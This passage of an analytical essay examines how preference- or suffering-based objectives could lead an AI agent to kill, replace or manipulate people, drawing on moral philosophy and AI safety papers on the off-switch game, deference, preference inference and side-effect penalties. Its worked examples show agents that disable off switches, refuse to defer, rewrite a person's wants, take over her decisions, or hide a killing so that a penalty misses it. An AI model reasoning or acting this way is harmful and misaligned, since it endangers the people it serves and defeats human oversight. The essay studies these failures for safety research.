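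Antifrustrationism doesn't by itself imply that killing people is good. The teacher already wants to go on living, and whether murdering her is bad on this view depends on a further claim about whether death frustrates that wish or makes it lapse.

If death does frustrate the preference, an antifrustrationist could measure how far each outcome falls short of the 100 that the teacher gave to a long life with a healthy knee. The life the agent could arrange scores 80, which is 20 short, and dying tonight scores 5, which is 95 short, so the agent should keep her alive.

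The result can change when the agent decides for a whole population. Suppose everyone alive is like the teacher, and four later generations of the same size would also fall short by 20 points per person. Killing everyone tonight creates a shortfall of 95 points per person. Letting history continue creates a shortfall of 20 for each of the five generations, or 100 in total, so killing everyone scores better. Preventing all births would score better still. If this added 30 points per living person in frustrated hopes for children and grandchildren, the total would be only 50. In this example, antifrustrationism favours an empty future, and the agent would kill people only if it had no gentler way to bring one about.

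### Smart's objection and some replies

R. N. Smart imagines a ruler who can destroy humanity painlessly and so faces a similar choice, but about suffering rather than frustration. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart also applies the argument to ordinary murder. If reducing suffering is all that matters, a painless killing benefits its victim. Smart grants that relatives may grieve, but thinks that on this theory it would be irrational to grieve for the victim's sake. He also thinks the state could prevent disorder by issuing licences to kill. The killing needn't be painless, because a quick stab in the back usually hurts less than the toothache and illness the victim would otherwise have had.

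A painless killing causes its victim no suffering, but it may still frustrate her wish to live. An antifrustrationist who counts that frustration can therefore reject Smart's claim about murder, but would find it harder to reject his claim about the whole human race.

Smart considers a reply that Karl Popper could make. Popper also proposed that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and a ruler who kills everyone is presumably a tyrant. Smart answers that tyranny is bad because of the misery it causes in the long run, and there is no long run once everyone is dead. If opposition to tyranny is instead a separate principle, it conflicts with the duty to minimise suffering, and Smart thinks that anyone who takes this duty seriously would put the duty first.

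A page from BLTC Research comes closer to accepting Smart's conclusion. It argues that people who say no suffering could be bad enough to justify ending the world wouldn't be willing to test that claim on themselves. That may be true of torture, but it doesn't defend the theory in Smart's more ordinary cases, where killing someone spares them only toothache.

Another reply is to change the theory. In *Exit duty generator*, Häyry replaces suffering with frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy. If reducing some people's frustration would increase that of others, he postpones the verdict until there has been a fuller ethical analysis, so Smart's ruler would at least have to wait before acting. *On Matti Häyry's exit duty generator*, a commentary, compares this revision to Singer's earlier reform of classical utilitarianism. Häyry's theory would be hard to turn into a score for an agent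 to maximise, though, because the agent would need a number for every outcome, including the disputed ones.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) discusses reasons why killing everyone might not reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Humans, had they lived, might also have reduced suffering elsewhere in the universe. These reasons have some force for a human ruler with a bomb, but less for a very capable agent that would outlast its victims, since it could prevent sentient life from returning.

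### Singer's moral ledger

Peter Singer adopted a view much like antifrustrationism to show that killing people is wrong. He was a preference utilitarian when he wrote *Practical Ethics* (three editions, 1979–2011), and he held that a person's preference to go on living makes it wrong to kill her unless contrary preferences outweigh it. He thought that an animal with no conception of its own future can't have this preference, so he concluded that it could be permissible to kill such an animal painlessly and create another whose life would be at least as good. He called these animals "replaceable" and wanted to show that persons, who can see themselves as existing over time, are not.

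The legal philosopher Herbert Hart saw a gap in the argument. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too.

Singer answered with what he calls the debit view, on which creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels the debit. He points out that people don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. They welcome a new desire only if it helps them get something they already want. So a replacement whose desires are all satisfied adds nothing to the ledger, and can't make up for the frustrated desires of the person who died.

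Under Wei Dai's sum over everyone who ever exists, an AI gained by killing Ann, Ben and Carol to make room for two people who rate everything at 1. Under the debit view, the AI would minimise the total amount by which people's ratings fall short of 1. If it left the three alone, their ratings would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the total would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0. If it killed them, each would rate that history at 0.05, and the total would be 2.85. The newcomers would add nothing to the total, however many there were.

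But the debit view protects people only if their unsatisfied preferences still count as debits after they die. If a designer adopts the view to stop an agent from replacing people, but lets preferences lapse at death, the agent has a reason to kill people even without replacing them.

The debit view also doesn't protect people from the existing preferences of others. In an online discussion of an extract from the third edition (Singer 2011, *Taking Life*), the philosopher R. G. Frey imagined that millions of people come to want someone dead. They are not replacements, so their desires count in full, and together they could outweigh the victim's. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, similarly argues that Singer can't rule out a case in which killing one person is the only way to satisfy another's stronger preferences. In reply to Frey, Singer accepted that all desires,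 even a sadist's, count at the most fundamental level. He relied on moral and legal rules to discourage such desires and give them no weight in everyday decisions.

The strength of a person's wish may not count against killing her. Zuolo quotes the philosopher S. Uniacke's point that if killing is wrong because it prevents people from fulfilling their preferences, then extinguishing a preference that was going to be frustrated anyway prevents something bad, and the stronger the preference, the worse the outcome prevented. Suppose a teacher desperately wants to live to see her great-grandchildren but has a disease that will kill her long before then. On this reasoning, her desperation is a reason to end the wish.

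In the same discussion, Singer explained that credits in the ledger can outweigh debits. He had meant only that creating someone with an equally good life doesn't make up for killing a person, and he allowed that it might be justifiable to kill one being to replace it with another whose life would be much better. He also acknowledged that the debit view has problems, and said he had become more open to the idea that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them.

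Persson (1995) had already noted, in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, that Singer also says the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether the whole experience is desirable. Persson finds this hard to reconcile with the ledger and thinks it sounds more like classical utilitarianism, which counts pleasure. If getting thirsty on a long walk and then drinking from a cold spring can be desirable as a whole, the balance sometimes ends above zero.

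### McMahan's objections

McMahan (2025) argues in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?* that the debit view is untenable. He accepts it for conditional desires, which usually include thirst, though he notes that drinking can be an intense pleasure for someone dehydrated enough. But he thinks the view fails for categorical desires, such as the teacher's wish to finish a second book.

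People start life with no desires. If satisfying a desire only returns them to the neutral state they were in before they had it, satisfying desires can never make anyone's life better than neutral. A theory that found value only in preferences would then imply that no life is worth living. McMahan concludes that satisfying a categorical desire must be a positive good, and that if it is good for someone who already exists, it should also be good for someone an agent brings into existence.

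Existing people also need new desires, because they keep satisfying the old ones. Singer could say that people already want to go on having a good life, and welcome new desires as a means to that. McMahan replies that, on the debit view, a good life can consist only in satisfying the desires a person already has, so new ones would bring the risk of frustration and no benefit. He also quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that people can't be happy unless they lack some of the things they want. An agent that satisfied the teacher's every wish the moment she formed it might therefore make her life worse.

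Singer knew that his view seemed to make it wrong to have children, a position called antinatalism. To avoid this, he added a second kind of value, which includes pleasure, love and knowledge and doesn't depend on preferences. McMahan argues that this makes people replaceable again. Suppose a child's life would contain 300 points of frustration and 500 points of pleasure. If the pleasure can outweigh the frustration, having the child is a gain of 200. Suppose also that killing an adult loses 1,000 points, including the pleasures she would have had. Six such children add 1,200, so on this view an agent that could create them only by killing her should do so. Singer could rule that no amount of pleasure outweighs a frustrated preference, but then having the child would again be wrong.

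Singer could also count only the preferences of people who will exist whatever the agent does. Creating new people would then add no value, so nobody would be replaceable. But the theory would also give no preference-based reason not to create a child whose every desire would be frustrated, and both philosophers reject it for this reason.

McMahan agrees with Singer that persons aren't replaceable, but supports this differently. On his account of why death is bad, a person usually has a strong interest in going on living, and he thinks that the moral reason to respect it is stronger than the reason to create someone else with an equally good life. (He does accept a limited form of replaceability for fetuses and newborn infants, whose psychological connections to their future are very weak.)

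Enough weaker reasons can still outweigh a stronger one, so McMahan adds a constraint against killing people who haven't made themselves liable to it, for example by attacking someone. He doesn't think any constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, but he thinks it never is in practice. His confidence is reasonable for humans, who can't create large numbers of happy people by killing someone. An agent that could create billions of them would be closer to those extreme conditions.

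### Changing the want to fit the facts

If someone wants a thing she doesn't have, an agent can satisfy her either by providing it or by changing what she wants. Zinke gives two cases in which changing the preference seems right. In one, a teenager longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and no lessons will help, so her parents might interest her in painting or sport instead. In the other, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to spend it together, but one prefers the sea and the other the mountains. A friend who wanted both to be satisfied would have to persuade at least one of them to want something different.

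But if only the amount of satisfaction matters, the method could be used in any situation. Zinke points out that an agent could respond to a starving man by persuading him that he wants to die. Zinke argues that people's preferences about their preferences don't prevent this, because the agent can change those first. If the teenager wants nobody to talk her out of singing, the agent need only change that wish before the wish to sing. So the teacher can't protect her wish to live by also wishing that nobody tamper with it.

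Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine". It deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already true. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will passionately prefer that it did. A theory that aims only to maximise satisfaction implies that everyone has a duty to connect themselves and everyone else to the machine. Zinke expects many people to find this counterintuitive.

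A possible solution is to satisfy people's actual preferences and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This permits the parents' approach and rules out the machine. But an agent could still remove the teacher's wish never to die, because that wish is also impossible to satisfy. Zinke worries that the principle has no basis in preference utilitarianism. The reasons for respecting someone's actual preferences seem to involve autonomy, or people shaping their own desires, and these don't fit naturally into a theory on which only satisfaction matters.

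Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, faces much the same difficulty as Carroll and colleagues in choosing which desires to use when judging a change in what someone wants. Nearly every change looks like a mistake if it is judged by the person's earlier desires, even giving up a childhood ambition to be an astronaut, while the best change by their later desires is to want whatever happens. Forrester's machine makes its users want whatever happens, and they slide into lethargy because they no longer want to change anything.

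Requiring desires to be coherent doesn't help much. Forrester notes that someone with no desires has a perfectly coherent set of them, and by the same reasoning so does a corpse. He proposes giving a satisfied desire more weight the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object deserves to be wanted. A person who leaves the machine wanting every injustice in the world then gains little from having those desires satisfied. This abandons the idea that a person's own desires settle what is good for her. It also requires the designer of a score to decide which desires are fitting.

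*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a pill with less bizarre effects, adapted from an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happily married philosopher loves his family, his work and mountain biking. The pill would make him abandon all of them, live modestly and greatly enjoy reading about science. He would be happier over his lifetime and have more of his desires satisfied, but he doesn't want to take the pill. The post argues that, in that case, taking it would be worse for him.

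People do misjudge their own interests, often by neglecting how they will feel later, but the post distinguishes this from the philosopher's refusal to take the pill. A student who ignores her future toothache will still feel it, whereas the philosopher will never have the attitudes he is ignoring unless he takes the pill, so it isn't clear why he should care about them. Derek Parfit had described a blunter case, in which someone offers to addict a person to a drug and supply it for free. Each morning the addict would have an extremely strong desire for an injection and could satisfy it at once. Adding up satisfied desires implies that accepting the offer would make the person's life better, though most people would refuse.

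The post favours "preference-affecting" views, which support satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. Antifrustrationism is also neutral about this. So although antifrustrationism makes an empty world look ideal, it also explains why nobody should force the pill on the philosopher, since his new satisfactions can't make up for frustrating his old wishes.

### Is killing an extreme way of changing someone?

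The post calls killing and replacing someone a more extreme form of changing their attitudes, because nothing of the person's identity survives. In both cases, an agent replaces wants that are hard to satisfy with easier ones and counts the difference as a gain. The two may also differ only in degree. McMahan thinks that new desires make a person's life better only if she keeps a high degree of psychological continuity, and a strong enough pill could leave her with almost none.

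Zinke's machine deletes preferences and creates new ones, while killing someone without replacing them only deletes preferences. An agent whose score gives credit for satisfied preferences therefore gains more by rewriting the teacher's preferences than by killing her. If the score counts only frustrations, which lapse at death, killing her is enough.

Killing a person also differs from changing their preferences because it can't be undone and the person can't be consulted afterwards. A second pill could restore the philosopher's old attitudes, and he could then say that taking the first had been a mistake. Someone who has been talked out of a career in music can take up singing again. An agent that is unsure what people want should therefore be far more reluctant to kill them than to influence them. A designer can also block both killing and influencing people, as Hibbard does by letting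 only today's people do the rating.

### Replacing everyone for a higher total

Knutsson's comparison of two kinds of utilitarianism suggests that measuring happiness instead of preferences would remove only some of these problems. Negative utilitarianism, as he defines it, is the view that people should minimise total negative well-being, while traditional utilitarianism is the view that they should maximise positive well-being minus negative well-being.

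Smart thought that traditional utilitarianism does better in cases involving killing, since it counts the happiness the victims would have had. Knutsson replies with a case called Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill everyone painlessly and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. It has the same implication in Suboptimal Paradise, where the present inhabitants don't suffer at all.

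Negative utilitarianism recommends killing everyone in a paradise if that would prevent one brief, mild pain. But it sometimes forbids a killing that traditional utilitarianism requires. Suppose the world's future contains 100 units of positive well-being and 40 of negative, and killing everyone would make way for a population with 300 and 90. Traditional utilitarianism requires the killing because net well-being would rise from 60 to 210, but negative utilitarianism forbids it because negative well-being would rise from 40 to 90.

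Traditional utilitarians can say that such a choice will never arise. Knutsson doubts that this favours them. He cites Brian Tomasik's view that artificial general intelligence is the only known technology very likely to cause complete human extinction, and that it would probably then create vast numbers of sentient beings. A negative utilitarian has reason to fear that outcome, while a traditional utilitarian who was confident that the new beings would be happy might welcome it. Utilitarians can also say that people should train themselves never to consider mass killing, because people with that habit do more good. Knutsson answers that the habit doesn't change which act is right under the theory, and that the best habits for a dictator may differ from those for everyone else.

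He thinks the killing in his replacement cases is harder to accept than in Smart's case, since people often accept killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. The comparison seems weak, because the animal is suffering and the attacker is dangerous, whereas most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither suffering nor dangerous. His more modest conclusion, that the traditional theory is at least as vulnerable, is easier to defend.

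The replacement problem isn't specific to happiness either. Knutsson describes a theory that also values beauty and so could recommend replacing the world with a more beautiful one. McMahan similarly argues that whether a utilitarian theory makes people replaceable depends on whether it counts the good of newcomers, not on whether it measures that good by pleasure or by preferences.

An agent that maximised happiness could kill everyone to make room for happier beings, and one that minimised suffering could kill everyone without replacing them. Preference scores have a particular problem with the victim's objection. Her wish to live is one of the preferences the agent is supposed to satisfy, but the agent may be able to eliminate it instead, by persuading her to give it up or by killing her.

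### What each commitment costs

The table assumes that the agent counts preferences one by one unless it says otherwise.

| Commitment | What it implies about killing | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Only frustrations count, and they lapse at death | Death is best for anyone who would otherwise have an unmet want | Murder benefits its victim |
| Only frustrations count, and those that death causes remain | Killing one person usually scores worse, but an empty future scores best | No life is better than never existing |
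| Satisfied preferences add to the total, including those of new people | Killing alone usually loses, but killing and replacing can win | People are replaceable |
| Only preferences that will exist whatever the agent does count | New people can't make up for a death, though existing people's wishes still might | No reason, for the child's own sake, to avoid creating a miserable child |
| Satisfied preferences count for more if they are fitting | Persuading someone to want death gains little, unless death is fitting for her to want | Someone other than the person judges her desires |
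| A constraint forbids killing, whatever the score | Killing is ruled out in all but extreme cases | The agent no longer simply maximises |

McMahan sketches a theory that Singer might have accepted. It treats satisfying existing preferences as a positive good that takes priority over the pleasure of beings who might be created. The theory allows people to have children and explains why it is wrong to create children who would be miserable. But McMahan notes that, without a constraint, it would still permit killing one person to create enough other people, or even enough well-off animals.

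*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* objects that if changing or killing someone really would be better for her, a constraint against it seems to stop the agent from helping her. A constraint that covers only the agent's own actions also gives it no reason to stop another agent from doing the same. If a designer adds such a constraint but leaves the score unchanged, the agent won't kill the teacher, but it will still count her death as an improvement and may do nothing to prevent it.

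## Models of agents that learn preferences from a living person

A constraint against killing doesn't change how the agent is scored. In Russell's approach, called an assistance game, the agent instead starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it from her. A dead person can't answer questions, so the agent seems to have a reason to keep her alive.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game in which a robot and a human face a single decision. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good or bad it would be for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once covers every way of stopping her from using the switch, including killing her.

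Suppose the agent is evaluating whether to move the teacher to a flat near her son. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would love it, a gain of 10 points for her, and a 30 per cent chance that she would be miserable away from her friends, a loss of 20.

- Moving her without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she will refuse if she would hate it.

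More generally, if an action brings a gain G with probability p and a loss L otherwise, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L and asking is worth pG. Asking beats acting by (1 − p)L and beats doing nothing by pG. Neither amount can be negative, so letting an informed person decide is worth at least as much as acting on the agent's best guess, and more unless the agent is already certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any range of possible values, provided the human is rational, meaning she allows the action when it is good for her and blocks it when it is bad. The robot must also treat her choice as evidence about what she wants. If it models her as pressing the switch at random, waiting is never better than its best alternative.

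### A dead person can't answer

The agent could also propose killing the teacher. In the frozen case, her death satisfied three more of her preferences about the world but frustrated two about her own life, each with weight w, so it was worth 3 − 2w to her. Suppose the agent gives an 80 per cent chance that w is 0.5, which makes death worth 2, and a 20 per cent chance that w is 3, which makes it worth −3. Killing her without asking has an expected value of 1. Asking has an expected value of 1.6, because she refuses if she cares strongly about living (w = 3), so the agent asks.

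Her death would also prevent her from correcting later mistakes. If the teacher hates the flat, she can complain and the agent can move her back, but she couldn't complain about being killed and the agent couldn't undo it. The agent would also have to guess what she would have wanted for her manuscript and her son. Suppose it faces ten such decisions, each with the same odds and stakes as the flat. It can expect 70 points from them if she is there to ask and 10 if she isn't, so her death would reduce its expected score by 60 points.

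This reason to keep her alive depends on the score still counting her preferences after she dies. If they lapse, the agent has no need to know what she wanted once she is dead. If the score also only subtracts for unmet wants, life can never score higher than death, whatever she wants. Her answers then have no value to the agent because they could not change its choice. Uncertainty about her preferences protects her only if those preferences affect how her death is scored.

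An agent that learns a teacher's preferences by asking her ten questions might ask them all in one afternoon and kill her that night. It needs her alive only for answers it can't get in advance, perhaps because nobody can foresee the questions or because she hasn't made up her mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their off-switch game, in which the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her use of the off switch. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. Similarly, the agent might learn the teacher's preferences after her death from her letters and her friends' memories.

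### Certainty removes the reason to ask

The teacher's answers become less valuable as the agent becomes surer of what they will be. The table uses the same stakes as the flat example and varies only the agent's confidence that she would approve.

| Confidence | Advantage of asking, per decision | Advantage over ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 60 |
| 90% | 2 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

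If the designer has set w at 0.5, killing her gains the agent 2 points, before subtracting the value of the lost information. At 99 per cent confidence that loss equals the gain, and above 99 per cent the agent does better by killing her. This limit is known as the problem of fully updated deference, a name for which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites the website Arbital.

A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, in which it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. When the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, they find that its incentive to defer is the sum of a positive term, which grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow her interests, and a negative term,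 which grows with how good or bad the robot expects the action to be and with the chance that she will overrule its best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A designer could keep the agent artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also mention that an agent that already knows a person's preferences still has a reason to consult her, because she may have information about the world that it lacks and so may recognise that its plan would be disastrous. This reason matters less for an agent that knows far more than she does.

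Otherwise, the teacher's safety depends on what the agent has learned. If it has correctly learned that she values the life it could arrange at 80 and dying tonight at 5, its certainty does her no harm. But if the designer based the agent's hypotheses on her requests, those hypotheses may not include a wish to live, and more evidence will only make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

### Two reasons the agent might not defer

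Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an uncertain agent might not defer, partly because it might not value learning. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is sure it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such agents sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating also takes too much computation in general, so a sensible agent would doubt that it will always update exactly. Neth points out that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

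The other reason is that the agent might not trust the answer. Neth adapts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average.

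Now suppose there is a small chance, e, that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e. If e is above about 1.2 per cent, this is less than 40, so Rob books without asking.

The same numbers could describe a painless death. An agent that started out believing that dying tonight was worth between −10 and 90 to the teacher would kill her without asking if it thought there was a 2 per cent chance that her answer would be misleading. That starting belief would be absurd, but the agent was made uncertain because nobody knew how to write down the right objective, and Neth suspects that the right starting beliefs are equally hard to write down. People also give misleading signals about death, as when the teacher groans on the stairs that she would be better off dead.

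Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, since it could hear her answer and book anyway. Neth's example therefore shows the difference between learning from Alice and deferring to her, which requires Rob to do what she says. Neth adds that deferring in almost all cases isn't enough if an exception could have irreversible effects, and gives human extinction as the most worrying example.

A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answers some of this. It proves again that a robot stays under the supervision of a rational human. If the human has limited rationality, the robot must explicitly model its uncertainty about what she wants in order to stay under her supervision. This is only a necessary condition, so the result is compatible with Neth's argument. The paper also shows that in some versions of the game the human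 gains nothing by lying, but this result doesn't address mishearing or self-deception.

The same paper proposes that an instruction to shut down should take priority over everything else the robot is doing. This is more practical than giving the teacher's survival infinite weight, because the agent could still drive her to see her son. But she can't give the instruction while she is asleep. The paper also requires that the robot not try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button. This would rule out killing her to stop her from pressing it, but it is less clear whether it would rule out killing her to clear her list of wants.

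Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sceptical of the danger. He argues that we need further assumptions to expect agents to resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. One reason is that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have, including human welfare and preference satisfaction, so an argument for alarm would have to assume that the agent lacks those goals. That is reasonable if satisfying preferences requires living people. It doesn't hold for a score that counts only unmet wants and drops them when people die, since extinction would then give a perfect score.

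### The same behaviour fits opposite wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise the more basic problem that behaviour alone can't show what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents her wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. The agent sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same ones.

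Suppose the teacher always looks both ways before crossing the road. There are at least three explanations:

- She wants to live and chooses sensible ways of doing so.
- She wants to die and always chooses whatever serves her wants worst.
- She wants nothing and crosses carefully out of habit.

An agent can extend each of the three explanations to fit her behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help it choose between them. If she wants to die, killing her gives her what she wants, and if she wants nothing, killing her makes no difference to her.

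An agent that chooses the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour could choose a wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the explanation that she perfectly defeats her own wants is about as simple as the explanation that she pursues them sensibly, because the program only has to reverse both the wants and the way she pursues them. The explanation that she wants nothing is among the simplest, since it needs only a description of her behaviour and a reward of zero. They argue, though they can't prove it, that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is more complicated.

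People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. A designer would have to give the agent some of these assumptions, such as that people who take trouble to stay alive usually want to live.

Looking at how someone makes decisions may also help an agent learn their preferences. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. She makes the same call for different reasons, which an agent could distinguish by looking at her calculation. To do this in a human brain, it would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

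### When the agent gains by taking over

An agent that has correctly learned what the teacher wants may still decide that she is bad at getting it. Suppose the agent could arrange a life that scores 80 by her preferences, but her mistakes, such as skipping her physiotherapy, would reduce this to 60. The agent gains 20 points by taking over her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that a robot that best satisfied people's preferences would stop letting irrational people decide for themselves. They note that their model doesn't represent self-determination, so it includes no loss when people are deprived of it.

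The agent may gain by changing the person's wants even if she makes no mistakes. Suppose it assigns a 99 per cent probability that her present wants are the ones that matter, and a 1 per cent probability that any new wants it creates would matter instead. It could make her want something that is easy to provide and that her present self would hardly mind. If the result scores 79.9 by her present wants and 100 by the new ones, its expected value is 0.99 × 79.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 80.1. That is slightly more than the 80 it would get by leaving her wants alone.

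Making the teacher want to die and then killing her is much less attractive to the agent. That outcome scores 5 by her present wants and 100 by her new ones, so its expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The agent would choose this only if it were at least about 79 per cent sure that the new wants were the ones that mattered. An agent like this is therefore more likely to take over the teacher's life than to end it, although once it has changed her wants it may no longer be able to learn from her that it was wrong.

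### Eight ways to judge an agent that changes people

Carroll and colleagues build this kind of influence into their model. At each step, the agent's action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes her wants, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so her present and future selves can rate the same event differently. A designer has to choose which selves' ratings the agent should add up.

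They compare eight choices and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. To apply these choices to a case where the person dies, a designer also has to decide what replaces their ratings after death. The last column of the table shows what each choice would mean for the teacher, assuming that she now wants to live and that missing ratings count as zero unless the column gives another rule.

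| Whose ratings count | Main fault | What it implies about death |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please | Killing gets one bad rating and then zeros, which is best if her remaining ratings would add up to less |
| Final: hers at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections | If her last wishes stand in for the missing ones, the agent can choose when to fix them |
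| Initial: hers at the start | Locks in her early wants, and may still change her | Killing scores badly, but so does respecting a later refusal of treatment |
| Natural shifts: those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and may still change her | Killing scores badly, but extra years after a rescue earn nothing |
| Constrained real-time: hers at each moment, with her wants developing as they would have without the system | Often permits little or nothing | Forbids killing, but also forbids rescue |
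| Myopic: only her next rating | Less capable, and can still influence her in one step | Discourages sudden killing, but not slow harm |
| Privileged: those of a self the designer considers correct | The designer must decide which self is correct | Depends on what that self thinks of her death |
| ParetoUD: every self she could become must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction | Forbids killing, but one possible self who wants to die can block a rescue |

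Under the real-time choice, the teacher's death is much like Bob's exposure to conspiracy theories, in that one bad rating is followed by better ones. Suppose she rates the step in which the agent kills her at −100 and each day alive at −3, for her three unmet wants. Over 34 days, living scores −102 and dying scores −100, so the agent kills her if it plans at least that far ahead. If she rates each day above zero, it keeps her alive. Carroll and colleagues also find that planning further ahead can make influence more worthwhile, though it can also reveal delayed harms. For example, clickbait may be worthwhile only for a system that ignores the later loss of trust.

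A myopic agent would not poison the teacher, because she would give that a very low rating. But it might offer her a cigarette every evening if she enjoyed each one.

The choices that use the world without the system as their baseline handle rescues poorly. Suppose the teacher will die of a heart attack next month unless the agent calls an ambulance. Under natural shifts, the self who is having the heart attack counts, and she wants help. But without the system she would have had no later selves, so no self rates the years the rescue gives her. The constrained choice forbids the rescue, because surviving would give her wants she would never otherwise have had.

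ParetoUD allows the rescue if every self she could become would want it, including selves she would become only if the agent manipulated her. If the agent could talk her into wanting to die, that possible self's preference can rule out the ambulance, even though the agent never talks her into it.

Judging by her initial wants resembles Hibbard's use of today's people as raters, and it clearly counts killing someone who wants to live as bad. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of their answers, is closest to judging by final wants, the option that gives the system the most freedom to influence people.

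No formula of this kind can always use the preferences of the right self. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is slumped on the sofa with her phone and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once it has nudged her, she is glad and wants more nudges. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the system to influence Diana and leave Bob alone.

The same difficulty arises with wishes to die. One person wants to die during a depression that will pass, and would later be glad that somebody had stopped her. Another is content, but an agent could persuade her to want death. Trusting the later self protects the first person and endangers the second, while trusting the earlier self does the reverse. To protect both, a designer has to decide that the wish to live should count for more, whichever wish comes first.

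### Penalties on side effects

A designer might try to limit the damage an agent does without first working out whose preferences should count. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces one such method, attainable utility preservation. It produced cautious behaviour that kept options open in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by simple rules.

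In an informal version of the idea, the agent gets a reward for its task minus a penalty for changing its own power, which is roughly its ability to achieve many different goals. An agent that makes paperclips would then have a reason not to copy itself or build lots of factories.

In an online discussion of this idea, one participant imagined an AI assistant meant to keep someone healthy, but whose objective is highest when the person is dead, because the dead can't get sick. A penalty on gains in power wouldn't stop the assistant from killing the patient, because the killing wouldn't give it more power. It would probably lose power, since people would likely switch it off. The reply was that the penalty was meant to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and that an agent might still do other bad things.

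Suppose the assistant scores 0.8 for the patient's health while she is alive and 1 once she is dead. It starts with 10 units of power and loses 0.1 points for each further unit it gains. If it kills her and people switch it off, it gains no power and loses no points, so killing her still earns the highest score, 1.

If the penalty also applies to lost power, the assistant loses all 10 units and its score falls to 0, so it keeps her alive. But if the death looks natural and people leave the assistant running, its power doesn't change and it scores 1 again. The two-sided penalty could therefore encourage it to hide what it has done.

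The designer could instead penalise reductions in the patient's power. Death takes away everything she can do, so killing her would carry the largest possible penalty. The designer would still have to decide how heavily to weight this penalty against the health score, much as someone had to choose w for the teacher. If the designer measures reductions against what would happen if the assistant did nothing, the penalty gives the assistant no reason to call an ambulance when she collapses.

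## Experiments: trained agents that end the task or change the user

Nobody seems to have tested the thought experiment directly by building an agent whose score comes from a person's wants, giving it the means to end that person's life, even in simulation, and watching what it did. But researchers have tested two parts of the argument separately: that an agent will stop a process when stopping scores better than continuing, and that it will change a person when that is easier than helping. They have also begun to test the argument's assumption that a trained agent pursues its score at all.

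### Agents that end their own episodes

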